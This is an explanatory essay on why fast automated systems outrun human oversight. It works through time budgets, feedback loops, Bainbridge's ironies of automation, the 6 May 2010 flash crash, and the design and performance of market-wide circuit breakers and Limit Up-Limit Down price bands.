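# Lessons from the flash crash and other automation failures for the safety of fast autonomous systems

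## Why speed makes automation failures harder to stop

When automation fails, its owners usually count on a person to notice, find the cause and step in. That works for a boiler that overheats over an afternoon, but much less well for a trading program. *Flying by the seat of their pants* (Baxter and Cartlidge, 2013) describes how the Dow Jones index of American share prices fell about 600 points in five minutes on 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, and regained most of them in the next twenty. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation.

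Automation failures usually start with a bad update, a false sensor reading or a badly chosen rule, and rarely with speed itself. But speed largely determines how much damage happens before anyone can respond, and whether a human response is worth planning for at all.

### The time budget

Between the start of a fault and the point where the harm becomes unacceptable there is a limited span, the time budget. Detection, decision and action all have to fit inside it. If the harm builds up at a steady rate, the relation is simple:

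harm before the stop = rate of harm × (detection time + decision time + action time)

Suppose an online shop uses a program to pay refunds. A bad update makes the program send £20 to customers who asked for nothing, fifty times a second, so the shop loses £1,000 a second. After four minutes, an employee notices that the bank balance looks odd. She spends five minutes working out which program is responsible and another minute switching it off. By then the shop has lost £600,000. If a clerk had made the same mistake by hand, at one refund a minute, and had also been stopped after ten minutes, the shop would have lost £200.

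If the shop can survive a loss of £60,000, its time budget is 60 seconds, which ran out three minutes before anyone looked at the balance. A faster off-switch would hardly have helped, since cutting the last step from a minute to a second saves only £59,000. Noticing sooner would help more, as would capping the number of refunds per minute to slow the losses. A pre-action check, an automatic test that a command must pass before it takes effect, would be better still, because if it catches the error, the harm never starts.

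Regulated industries have used versions of this idea for years. In ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, the "fault tolerant time interval" is the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, and the car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within it. Because the interval is a minimum, engineers have to design for the worst driving situation, where it is shortest. In *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) point out that engineers can record definitively when a fault begins but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the danger begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, computed from factors such as distance, relative speed and road conditions, with a set threshold that marks the onset of danger. Setting the end of any time budget involves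 the same problem, because someone must first decide how much harm is too much.

A time budget can also mislead if it starts too late. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) gives criteria for judging what staff at a nuclear plant can do by hand after a fire. It counts "available time" from the cue, the alarm or reading that prompts staff to act, rather than from the fault itself. The gap between fault and cue may be small with good fire detectors, but it can be most of the total time when software's faulty output looks like ordinary business. The time budget as defined here therefore starts at the fault.

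The same guidance distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds within the available time once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible. To show that it is reliable, the plant must demonstrate that different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. The Commission also wants a timed demonstration by a randomly selected crew, plus a margin of extra time because no drill reproduces a real fire. This demanding test is also useful for judging any claim that "a human can always switch it off".

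### Feedback loops and common-mode failure

The formula assumes a steady rate of harm, but the rate often varies. In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as its input. A thermostat is part of a damping loop, in which the heating cuts out as the room warms and the temperature settles. In an amplifying loop, each change causes a larger one.

Suppose that each wrong refund in the invented shop produces a confirmation message, and that the program processes some of these messages as new requests, so that the amount lost each minute doubles. The shop loses £60,000 in the first minute, £120,000 in the second and more than £30 million in the tenth, for a total of about £61 million. If the employee had taken five minutes instead of ten, the total would have been under £2 million. Halving the response time would halve the harm from a steady fault, but in this case it reduces the harm by 97 per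 cent. An early, crude stop can therefore prevent more harm than a later, well-judged one.

Amplifying loops can arise even in carefully designed systems. Cliff, O'Hara and colleagues, in *The Future of Computer Trading in the Financial Markets*, a working paper for a British government review, place them "within well-intentioned management and control processes". The paper reports no direct evidence that fast computer trading had made prices more volatile in general, and its concern is with specific circumstances. Loops can also arise when every program is working as intended. If one bookseller's program always asks a little more than a rival's price, and the rival's program stays just below the first, both prices climb until someone notices. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2020), in *Move Fast and Break Things*, mentions a book, *The Making of a Fly*, that reached almost $24 million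 on Amazon under algorithmic pricing.

When one machine has a fault, its owner can use a kill switch, a control that stops a single system or participant entirely. But if several machines each work as designed and cause harm through their responses to one another, there may be no single machine to switch off, and inspecting each program separately may reveal no fault. A circuit breaker works better in that case. It automatically pauses activity when a measured quantity, such as a price fall, passes a set threshold, which interrupts the feedback loop without anyone having to know which participant is driving it.

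A third pattern is common-mode failure, in which many units fail at once because they share a component, a design, an input or a rule. Backup units, a common safeguard in engineering, do not protect against this. A second pump protects a plant if a bearing wears out in the first, but not if both pumps have the same design error. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a chip maker's safety glossary, makes the same point about duplicated electronics, where a design error would make both copies behave in the same faulty way.

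Shared design can also create a feedback loop. If many trading programs follow the same selling rule, one fall in price triggers them all, and their sales push the price down again. The British Government Office for Science's *Computer trading* describes this lack of diversity among strategies as a source of future feedback risk.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Human monitoring is a weak safeguard against these failures, though it is the usual one. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, using process plants and flight decks where a computer handles normal operation and a human operator takes over when something abnormal happens. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the rare, hard cases, and automation has removed the daily practice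 that would have prepared the operator for them.

Bainbridge did not speak of a time budget, but her observations bear on each part of it.

The first difficulty is noticing the failure. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites vigilance studies that found even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a failure by compensating for a drift until the drift is beyond control, so Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

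An operator called in by an alarm then has to decide what to do based on minimal information. People who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators' deeper knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

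Physical skill decays as well, especially timing. An operator who is out of practice overshoots the target, makes the process oscillate, and then cannot easily tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the oscillation. But operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than average.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the human monitor has "an impossible task", even when alert and well practised. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and from more variables, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, even though people gave the computer the job because human judgement was not good enough.

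In her account, the right response depends on how fast the failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process can keep running for several minutes while an operator thinks, the operator can handle the shutdown. For somewhat faster failures, operators may be able to gain time with responses practiced on a realistic simulator. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she concluded that nobody should build the process.

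She also saw that some systems cannot safely be switched off. An aircraft in the air has to be stabilised, so its safe state (the condition a system is designed to enter when it can no longer operate normally) cannot be "off". Her last irony is that the automated systems that need human help least often may need the largest investment in training.

*Ironies of Automation* is five pages long and reports no experiment of its own. The half-hour figure comes from vigilance research published in 1950, and we can't assume it holds for every screen and job. The argument about real-time checking is stronger because it follows from the difference in speed alone. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) revisited the question using published case studies from three fields. It found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies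 remained, though the case studies could not show how widespread the problems were.

### What trading might borrow from aviation

A high-frequency trader is a firm whose computers trade very often, in fractions of a second, and hold small positions briefly. People at such firms mostly set strategies and watch them run, like the operators Bainbridge described, but with far less time to respond. Baxter and Cartlidge report that a person needs about 150 to 200 milliseconds to respond to a simple sound or light, while the fastest trades at the time took around 10 microseconds. At that speed, 15,000 to 20,000 trades could happen one after another before a person reacted to a beep, and understanding what the beep meant would take longer.

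In 2012, Cartlidge and a colleague, Dave Cliff, ran a laboratory market in which people and trading programs traded side by side. When the programs responded within 100 milliseconds, people and programs traded with each other less than would be expected in a fully mixed market. This separation shrank when the experimenters slowed the programs to something closer to human speed. A more important finding came from an accidental bug that made the programs trade at prices far from the sensible level. Although the market was simple, nobody noticed the bug while it was running, and the experimenters found it only in later analysis. One laboratory study is limited evidence about real exchanges, but this one clearly shows that people can miss a malfunction even when they are present and paying attention.

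Aviation had dealt with some of these problems for longer, and the two researchers propose adopting several of its practices. They suggest that the way a shutdown is decided should depend on its consequences. A failing trading system could be shut down automatically, as an aircraft may isolate a faulty piece of equipment, while closing a whole exchange should involve traders, regulators and exchange staff. They also want failures to be immediately obvious, software to be tested or certified before use, and investigators to be independent of the regulator and have data as good as a flight recorder's. Trading systems changed much faster than aircraft systems, however. Trading firms typically brought in new algorithms every few weeks, while one aircraft datalink dating from 1975 became mandatory for some European flights in 2005.

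Other practices from aviation transfer poorly to markets. Air traffic controllers work at their displays for limited periods to stay alert, but even a rested trader cannot follow trades that happen in microseconds. Aviation also has built-in bottlenecks, because aircraft must queue for a limited number of runways. Markets have no equivalent, so any bottleneck must be created deliberately. Baxter and Cartlidge point to one such proposal, a minimum resting period on trades, suggested by Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England.

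The argument rests on an analogy with aviation, and Baxter and Cartlidge tested none of the proposals. They warn against copying aviation blindly and note that following a checklist can make a bad situation worse. They also report that pilots' manual skills were eroding as cockpits became more automated, so aviation had not escaped the ironies of automation either.

### Rules written for slower activity

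Chesterman focuses on law rather than operators. He argues that speed alone can make a rule ineffective, even when the activity is lawful and only its pace has changed. He also argues that speed can make some harms impossible to contain, stop or detect.

Chesterman's clearest example is competition law. Companies may not agree to fix prices, and to prove that they did, authorities have traditionally looked for a meeting of minds. But if each seller's software instantly matches a rival's price cut, cutting prices wins no customers, so no seller has a reason to do it, and the programs may settle on raising prices in parallel. Buyers then pay more, as they would under a cartel, even though there was no meeting of minds and perhaps no intent. Circuit breakers, which halt trading, were also designed for people. Exchanges introduced them after the crash of 1987 to give panicking people time to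 make rational decisions, but as Chesterman observes, trading algorithms don't generally suffer from a lack of rational decision-making.

The natural response is to slow the systems down. Exchanges can add small delays, or match orders in batches every tenth of a second instead of one by one, and one proposal would make some online sellers wait twelve hours before changing a price. Chesterman accepts that such measures may be the only way to keep using rules built for a human timescale, but he doubts they are enough, because slowing a system down may destroy what made it valuable and the approach seems to him unsustainable while computers keep getting faster. He thinks new rules and institutions will be necessary, with some role for AI in investigating and upholding the law.

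The first objection is valid, though how much it matters will vary from case to case. The second seems weaker for a market than for the open internet, because every order must pass through systems the exchange controls, and the exchange can delay orders there however fast outside computers become. Information spreading between countries passes through no such control point. It also follows from the time budget that a pause helps only if a person or an automatic check uses it to find and remove the cause, since otherwise the same harm resumes a little later.

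### How the cases were chosen

The cases that follow date from 2010 to 2026 and come from trading, driving, aviation, computing and AI agents. Each has an official or first-hand account and shows a safeguard working, failing or missing. Failures that a safeguard stopped early seldom get an official report, so this selection favours dramatic failures. The cases can show how attempts to stop a system fail and sometimes why they worked, but not how often fast systems go wrong.

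## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, as investors worried about government debt in Greece and the rest of Europe. By 2:40 p.m. New York time, the S&P 500 index of large American companies was more than 4 per cent below the previous day's close. It lost about as much again within the next seven minutes, then regained most of that second loss by 3:00 p.m.

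The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash together. Their staffs' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces the second fall to one large selling program in the futures market. It is still the usual starting point, though the exchange, several economists and eventually American prosecutors have disputed parts of it or added to it.

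### Futures, shares and arbitrage

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. The E-mini, the contract at the centre of the crash, is in effect a bet on the S&P 500. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or $55,000 when the index stands at 1,100. No shares are delivered when the contract ends; the loser pays the winner the difference in cash. An investor who sells one E-mini at 1,100 gains $2,500 if the index drops to 1,050. If she also owns shares, that gain offsets some of her losses on them, so traders call such a sale a hedge.

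The E-mini trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic platform. Shares trade on many exchanges, and so does SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades all day like a share. The prices of all three should move together. If E-minis become cheaper than SPY, a trader can buy E-minis, sell SPY at the same time and keep the difference. This is called arbitrage, and enough of it closes the gap between the two prices. It also carries selling pressure from one market to the other, because an arbitrageur who buys E-minis from an anxious seller sells shares or SPY to balance the purchase.

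In the weeks after the crash, SEC and CFTC (2010) staff presented preliminary figures showing how far each price had fallen since the previous day's close.

| Time (Eastern) | S&P 500 index | E-mini futures | SPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | −1.78% | −1.78% | −1.81% |
| 2:40 | −4.35% | −4.43% | −4.45% |
| Low, 2:45 to 2:47 | −8.58% | −9.18% | −10.12% |
| 3:00 | −4.90% | −5.12% | −5.05% |
| 4:00 | −3.30% | −3.48% | −3.37% |

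### A program with no price limit

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The company set it to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no minimum price and no minimum time over which to spread the sales. CFTC and SEC staff found that when the company had sold on this scale before, it combined manual orders with several programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole order took about twenty minutes.

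Many of the first buyers were intermediaries, firms that buy from people who want to sell now and soon afterwards sell to people who want to buy. They earn small amounts on many trades and keep their holdings small, because one price move against a large holding can wipe out the gains from many trades. The busiest of them were high-frequency traders. None was obliged to stay in the E-mini market when conditions worsened.

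At first there were enough buyers: intermediaries, some long-term investors, and arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis while selling SPY and individual shares. But the intermediaries had little capacity to hold contracts. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used trading records for every account in the market and found that the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower intermediaries never more than 1,500.

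Shortly before the low, the high-frequency traders began to sell what they had bought. The price fell sharply as they sold about 2,000 contracts to whoever was still bidding. They were also trading rapidly with one another. CFTC and SEC staff counted more than 27,000 contracts traded by high-frequency traders in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, about half of all the volume. Over those 14 seconds, the firms' net holdings rose by only about 200 contracts.

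Meanwhile liquidity, the amount people can buy or sell without moving the price much, was running out. By 2:45:28 the offers to buy E-minis in the order book, the exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell, totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the total at the start of the day. In normal trading earlier that week, that many contracts were traded in about eleven seconds.

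### The 9 per cent rule in numbers

The rule ties the program's selling to trading volume, which counts a trade between two high-frequency traders the same as a purchase by a pension fund that plans to keep the contract for months. The rule looks cautious because a seller who supplies only 9 per cent of the trading should be hard to notice, and the program slows down if the market goes quiet.

In a hypothetical market, other people trade a constant 10,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. It sells 900 contracts in the first minute. If the buyers keep them, total volume is 10,900, the program sells 981 in the second minute, and its pace soon settles at 989. If intermediaries instead buy the 900 and pass each one on five more times within the minute, those contracts add 5,400 to volume. The total reaches 15,400, and the program sells 1,386 in the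 second minute. It sells faster even though no new buyers have arrived and the first 900 contracts are still with firms that don't want to keep them.

| Minute | Sold if buyers keep each contract | Sold if each changes hands five more times | Sold if each changes hands twelve more times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,953 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 3,185 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,626 |
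| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 6,313 |

If B is the volume that other people trade regardless, and n is the number of times each contract changes hands within the minute, counting the program's own sale, the relation is:

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (B + n × this minute's sales)

So each contract sold adds 0.09 × n contracts to the next minute's sales. If n is below about 11, each contract adds less than one, and selling levels off at a higher pace. Above that, sales keep growing until the order is finished, through the same kind of amplifying feedback loop that made the invented shop's refund losses grow so quickly. Which case occurs depends on how other firms behave, which the seller doesn't control.

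Nobody can determine the real n from the trading records, because E-mini contracts are identical and a buyer cannot tell which ones came from the fund. The speeding-up is easier to see. Between 3 and 5 May, the market traded an average of 98.67 contracts a second, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, or about 5,900 a minute. At that volume, the fund would have sold about 530 contracts a minute under the rule and taken about two hours and twenty minutes to complete the order.

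Much of the extra volume on 6 May came from people trading for their own reasons on a frightening day. Still, Kyle argued in his lecture slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, that "hot potato" trading between fast firms sped up the fund's sales and probably increased their temporary effect on the price. The arithmetic supports the claim about speed. The claim about price is harder to establish because it depends on what the price would have done if the fund had sold more slowly. A fixed cap on contracts per minute would have broken the link between other firms' trading and the fund's selling. So would a rule that counted only purchases by traders who kept what they bought, if anyone could have identified those traders in time.

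### A five-second pause

The E-mini stopped falling when an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic took effect. The exchange had built it to deal with stop orders, which are instructions to sell (or buy) once the price reaches a chosen level. In a thin market, one stop order to sell can push the price down to the level that triggers the next, which pushes it down further.

Stop Logic interrupts a chain of stop orders before the trades happen. The exchange's matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, checks whether the chain would move the price outside a set range. For the E-mini the range was 6 index points in either direction, a little over half a per cent at that afternoon's prices. The safeguard is partly a pre-action check, because it acts before the trades take place, and partly a circuit breaker, because it pauses trading for everyone.

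Stop Logic tests only the size of the next jump in price, so the E-mini could fall 9 per cent in a day without triggering it, as long as there were always buyers slightly below the current price. That would explain why it took effect only after most of the fall, when the order book was nearly empty.

At 2:45:28 the matching engine entered what the exchange calls a reserve state. For five seconds traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no order could execute. The engine then ran the same kind of auction that opens each trading day, using the waiting orders to set a single starting price. It resumed continuous trading at 2:45:33.

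The auction matters because, in continuous trading, a large sell order trades at once with whatever bids are there. When bids are scarce, it trades at worse and worse prices, even if a better bid is half a second away. The pause gave that better bid time to arrive and kept sellers from using up the few existing bids in the meantime. Five seconds is far too short for a worried person to calm down or find out why the price is falling, so if such a pause helps, it helps by letting bids accumulate.

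There are good reasons to credit the Stop Logic pause with the rebound. The price steadied as soon as trading resumed, then began to climb, and SPY followed. SEC and CFTC staff noted in their slides that the rebound began with Stop Logic. CME Group, which owns the exchange, went further, saying in a public statement that the pause had let traders provide liquidity and had led to the rally that restored order in the share markets.

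The fund's own sales are, to my reading of the numbers, the most telling evidence.

By the time the price hit its low, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen and a half minutes, or roughly 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 while the price was rising, at about 6,000 a minute if the whole order took twenty minutes, as CME Group reported. The price rose even though the program was selling more than twice as fast, so something must have changed on the buyers' side, and the change came within seconds of the pause.

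The pause probably helped the price recover, given its timing and plausible mechanism, but the evidence does not prove that it did. Stop Logic takes effect just after a violent price move, when bargain hunters are also likely to appear, so a rebound would often follow even if the pause did nothing. CME Group also had an interest in praising its own safeguard. One event is not enough to tell whether, without the pause, the price would have turned ten seconds later or fallen another 10 per cent.

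### Shares for a penny

While the E-mini recovered, some individual shares and exchange-traded funds kept falling. Many firms that normally offered to buy them had trading programs that paused automatically after large price moves so that staff could check the data and the firm's risks. CFTC and SEC staff found that some of these firms then resumed trading with worse prices or smaller quantities, and that a significant number left the market altogether.

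It was sensible for any single firm to stop trading. But because so many firms had similar rules and saw the same falling prices, their safeguards produced a common-mode failure in which each firm reached its own safe state while the market as a whole lost its buyers.

Orders to sell kept coming. Many were stop-loss orders from private investors who wanted protection against a fall and probably expected to sell a few per cent down. Once triggered, such an order can sell at whatever price is available. In some cases the only prices left were stub quotes, which trading firms posted at absurd levels because they had to display a price and did not expect anyone to trade at it. Some shares traded for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000.

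Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices 60 per cent or more away from those at 2:40. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator agreed to cancel these trades. If a share had been priced at $40 at 2:40, a sale at $15 would be cancelled but a sale at $17 would stand.

The exchanges chose the 60 per cent threshold for cancelling trades after the event. A firm that bought at $15 and quickly resold at $30 could have its purchase cancelled but not its sale, and would then have to find the shares elsewhere. Anyone who expects this has a reason to stay out of the market just when buyers are most needed. CME Group asked for uniform cancellation standards set in advance and for an end to stub quotes. Regulators later acted on both, and introduced trading pauses for individual shares.

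### Sixteen fast accounts

Public debate after the crash was largely about high-frequency traders, and the best evidence on their role in the crash comes from Kirilenko and colleagues. Their data covered every regular daytime trade in the June E-mini contract from 3 to 6 May, across more than 15,000 accounts. For each trade, the data included the accounts on both sides, the price, the quantity and which side's order was already in the order book.

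E-mini traders had no official labels such as "market maker", so the economists sorted accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash. An account counted as an intermediary if it passed three tests:

- it traded at least 10 contracts on at least one of the days;
- its net position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5 per cent of its daily volume;
- its position during the day typically stayed within 0.5 per cent of its daily volume of where it ended.

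An account that traded 20,000 contracts a day could therefore end the day up to 1,000 contracts long or short, but its minute-by-minute position could typically differ from that final position by only about 100. The 16 busiest intermediaries became the "High Frequency Traders". On an average day, 15 of them were active and accounted for about a third of all volume. The other intermediaries, about 190 on an average day, became the "Market Makers". Both groups kept their labels on 6 May however they traded. This was a good choice because a definition based on trading during the crash would have excluded any firm that abandoned its usual habits.

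The two groups of intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. During the fall, accounts making large lasting sales sold 33,944 more contracts than accounts making large lasting purchases bought, over five times the most that the intermediaries held. A residual group of "Opportunistic Traders" bought most of the difference. Many of them were probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

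A crash like this can happen without bad news. The economists point to a model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang in which staying in the market all day is costly, so intermediaries keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden rush of sellers. When the rush comes, the price has to fall far enough to make them willing to buy more.

They then looked at whether the intermediaries had behaved differently during the crash. For each second, they compared the change in a group's holdings with the price change in that second and over the previous twenty. A traditional market maker buys as the price falls and sells as it rises, which steadies the market. The High Frequency Traders did the opposite over very short periods, including on ordinary days. While the price was falling on 6 May, only one of the estimated relationships between the High Frequency Traders' trading and price changes differed significantly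 from normal, but the Market Makers' pattern did change.

A second test suggests how the fast firms made some of their money. On ordinary days they accounted for about 34 per cent of the purchases that took up standing offers at the best price. Their share was almost 58 per cent for the last 100 contracts before that price rose and 15 per cent for the first 100 afterwards. This fits a strategy of buying from slower traders who have not yet updated their prices. The pattern was similar on the day of the crash.

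A program was not necessarily harmless just because its behavior "did not change". Quickly selling unwanted contracts does little harm when there are plenty of buyers but can do a lot when there are almost none, so testing the program on an ordinary day would have revealed nothing wrong.

The economists detected no change over thirteen and a half minutes, but that does not prove there was none. Because prices and holdings affect each other, they make no claim about cause. Their data also left out orders that never led to a trade, so a firm could have withdrawn half its offers to buy without the records directly showing it. The paper is not an independent check on the official account of the E-mini market, because CFTC and SEC staff had relied partly on an early version of it.

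### How much blame belongs to the seller

CME Group, which owns the exchange, rejected the emphasis on the fund. In a statement issued the day after the official findings, it called the fund's orders legitimate and consistent with market practice. It pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the fund made less than 5 per cent of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest.

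The 1.3 per cent figure is a poor measure of the fund's pressure on the market. Total volume includes each time fast traders passed contracts to one another, whereas the fund sold without buying back. Its sales produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year. The 75,000 contracts it sold were more than 12 times the 6,000 that intermediaries were willing to hold.

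The 5 per cent figure deserves more weight, although the program's rule may explain part of it. The program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled, its share of current trading would drop from 9 to 4.5 per cent. Even so, others made more than 95 per cent of sales in the worst minutes. Some were intermediaries passing contracts around, and some were traders with their own reasons to get out. The fund's order could have started the sharp fall without accounting for all of it.

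In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen argue for another explanation, that arbitrage between markets broke down. Normally, a large seller in one market reaches buyers in the others through arbitrageurs, who buy from the seller and resell elsewhere (Menkveld 2017). When arbitrageurs withdraw, the seller has only the local buyers, and the price can drop suddenly. This also hurts the seller, who receives the lower price.

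They looked for this in price gaps between markets, which should stay tiny while arbitrage is working. According to an article on the research in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, share prices on different exchanges diverged just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. The table of index falls also suggests a gap between markets. The falls in the E-mini and SPY were almost equal at 2:40 but differed by nearly a percentage point at their lows, though the two lows may have come at different moments.

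Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. Prices could have separated because arbitrageurs left, or arbitrageurs could have left because prices were moving too fast to trade on safely. Their explanation also fits poorly with the official one, in which arbitrage carried the selling from futures into shares. Both could be true if arbitrage spread the pressure at first and failed later. In that case, a pause is harder to design, because halting only one market also stops arbitrage between it and the markets that stay open.

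Accounts differed even on what types of orders the fund sent. Nanex, a market data company, claimed that the fund never sent orders that would execute immediately. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half were market orders, which trade at the best price available, and half were limit orders, which set a worst acceptable price.

In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they are filled. A large block of fake sell orders makes it look as if many people want to sell, so other traders and their programs lower their prices and the spoofer can buy cheaply. The authorities alleged that Sarao's orders had contributed to the imbalance in the order book on 6 May. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing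 and wire fraud.

Sarao's share of the responsibility remains contested. His fake sell orders could well have discouraged buyers when they were already scarce. But the authorities also accused him of spoofing on many other days, when no comparable crash followed, and the 2010 findings had explained the fall without reference to him. The account-level study can't show how much he contributed, because its data would not include orders he cancelled before they traded. His guilty plea established that he had placed fake orders, but not how much further they made the E-mini fall.

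## Trading halts since 2010: how they work and how they have performed

On 6 May 2010, American share markets already had a market-wide circuit breaker that would stop trading if the Dow fell 10 per cent. The Dow fell about 9 per cent and then recovered, so trading continued. Individual shares had no common price limit, which allowed some to trade for a penny.

The SEC then approved new rules to address both problems. Trading across the whole market now halts at lower thresholds when the S&P 500 falls sharply in a day, and Limit Up-Limit Down, a system of moving price bands, restrains sudden jumps in the prices of single shares.

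### Halting the whole market

Each morning a central data processor, which combines prices from all the exchanges, calculates levels 7, 13 and 20 per cent below the previous day's close of the S&P 500. If the index closed at 5,000, the levels are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. From 9:30, when regular trading opens, the processor checks a new index value against these levels every second.

When the index falls to 4,650, the processor sends a message and the exchanges stop trading in every share and share option for 15 minutes. Each share then reopens through an auction on the exchange that lists it. If the index then falls to 4,350, trading stops for another 15 minutes. Each of these two halts can happen only once a day, and neither can happen after 3:25 p.m. If the index falls to 4,000 at any time of day, the market closes until the next day.

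Regulators and exchanges arrived at these percentages largely by trial and error. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator with advisers from large trading and investment firms, describes the history. The first thresholds, set in 1988, were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, then equal to 12 and 19 per cent. As share prices rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but when the Dow reached the first of these on 27 October 1997, it had fallen only 4.5 per cent.

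Trading stopped at 2:36 that afternoon and resumed at 3:06. By 3:30 the Dow had lost another 200 points, which triggered the second halt and closed the market for the day. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.5 per cent on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little evidence of a shortage of buyers. In 1998 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 per cent, which proved too wide for the 2010 flash crash.

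### A price band that moves

Limit Up-Limit Down keeps each share's trades within a band around its average trade price over the previous five minutes. For large companies' shares priced above $3, the band extends 5 per cent either side, according to SmartAsset, a personal finance site. Smaller companies generally have wider bands.

Suppose the last five minutes brought five trades in such a share, at $40.40, $40.20, $40.00, $39.80 and $39.60. The reference price is their average, $40.00, and the band is:

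lower limit = 0.95 × $40.00 = $38.00

upper limit = 1.05 × $40.00 = $42.00

A large sell order now arrives. The order book holds small bids at $39.50 and $38.60, and the next bid is at $37.90. The order uses up the first two bids but cannot trade at $37.90, which is below the band. The unsold remainder becomes an offer to sell at $38.00.

When an offer rests at the lower limit of $38.00, the share enters what the New York Stock Exchange calls a limit state. Trading continues if, within 15 seconds, buyers take everything on offer at that price or the seller cancels. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on every exchange, then runs an auction to reopen trading. The processor issues no new price bands during the limit state, according to the broker Oppenheimer's *Limit Up / Limit Down*, so the limit can't fall while buyers decide.

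The 15 seconds help separate accidents from news. In an order in the Federal Register (2013), the SEC said the pauses are meant for price changes with a real cause, not for mistaken trades or a brief shortage of orders. If someone typed an extra zero into a sell order, buyers will probably take the shares at $38.00 within seconds. If the company has just lost its main customer, nobody will pay $38.00, and an auction can set a new price outside the old band.

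Because the band follows the price, only a fast fall can reach its lower limit. When a price drops steadily, its five-minute average equals the price two and a half minutes earlier. To reach the limit, the price must therefore drop by about 5 per cent in two and a half minutes, or roughly 2 per cent a minute. A share that loses 1 per cent a minute never reaches it, even though the share is down by about a quarter after half an hour.

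SEC staff have some evidence that the bands work. In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, Hughes, Ritter and Zhang counted large price jumps that quickly reversed. These were rarer under the bands than before single shares had any common limits. There was also some evidence that the bands did better than the simpler single-share breakers introduced soon after the flash crash. Comparing periods is a weak test, though, since a calmer market would have had fewer reversals even without the bands.

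### The morning of 24 August 2015

A harder test of trading halts came on Monday, August 24, 2015, when American markets opened sharply lower after falls at home and abroad. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, was already more than 5 per cent below Friday's close before the market opened at 9:30.

There were very few buyers. In the opening minutes, the quantity on offer near the best price was lower than on a normal morning by more than 70 per cent for the largest companies and more than 90 per cent for exchange-traded products, the wider family of funds that includes SPY. SPY was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35, and the shares it held were worth about 8 per cent less than on Friday, but the 7 per cent market-wide halt never triggered.

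The cause was that the S&P 500 index included out-of-date share prices. The New York Stock Exchange opened some shares by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies it listed. S&P calculated the index mainly from prices on each share's listing exchange, so it used Friday's closing price for every share that had not opened there. According to the SEC summary reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the published index was down only 5.2 per cent at its lowest. Many of the same shares were trading at much lower prices on other exchanges, and S&P later changed its method to include those prices.

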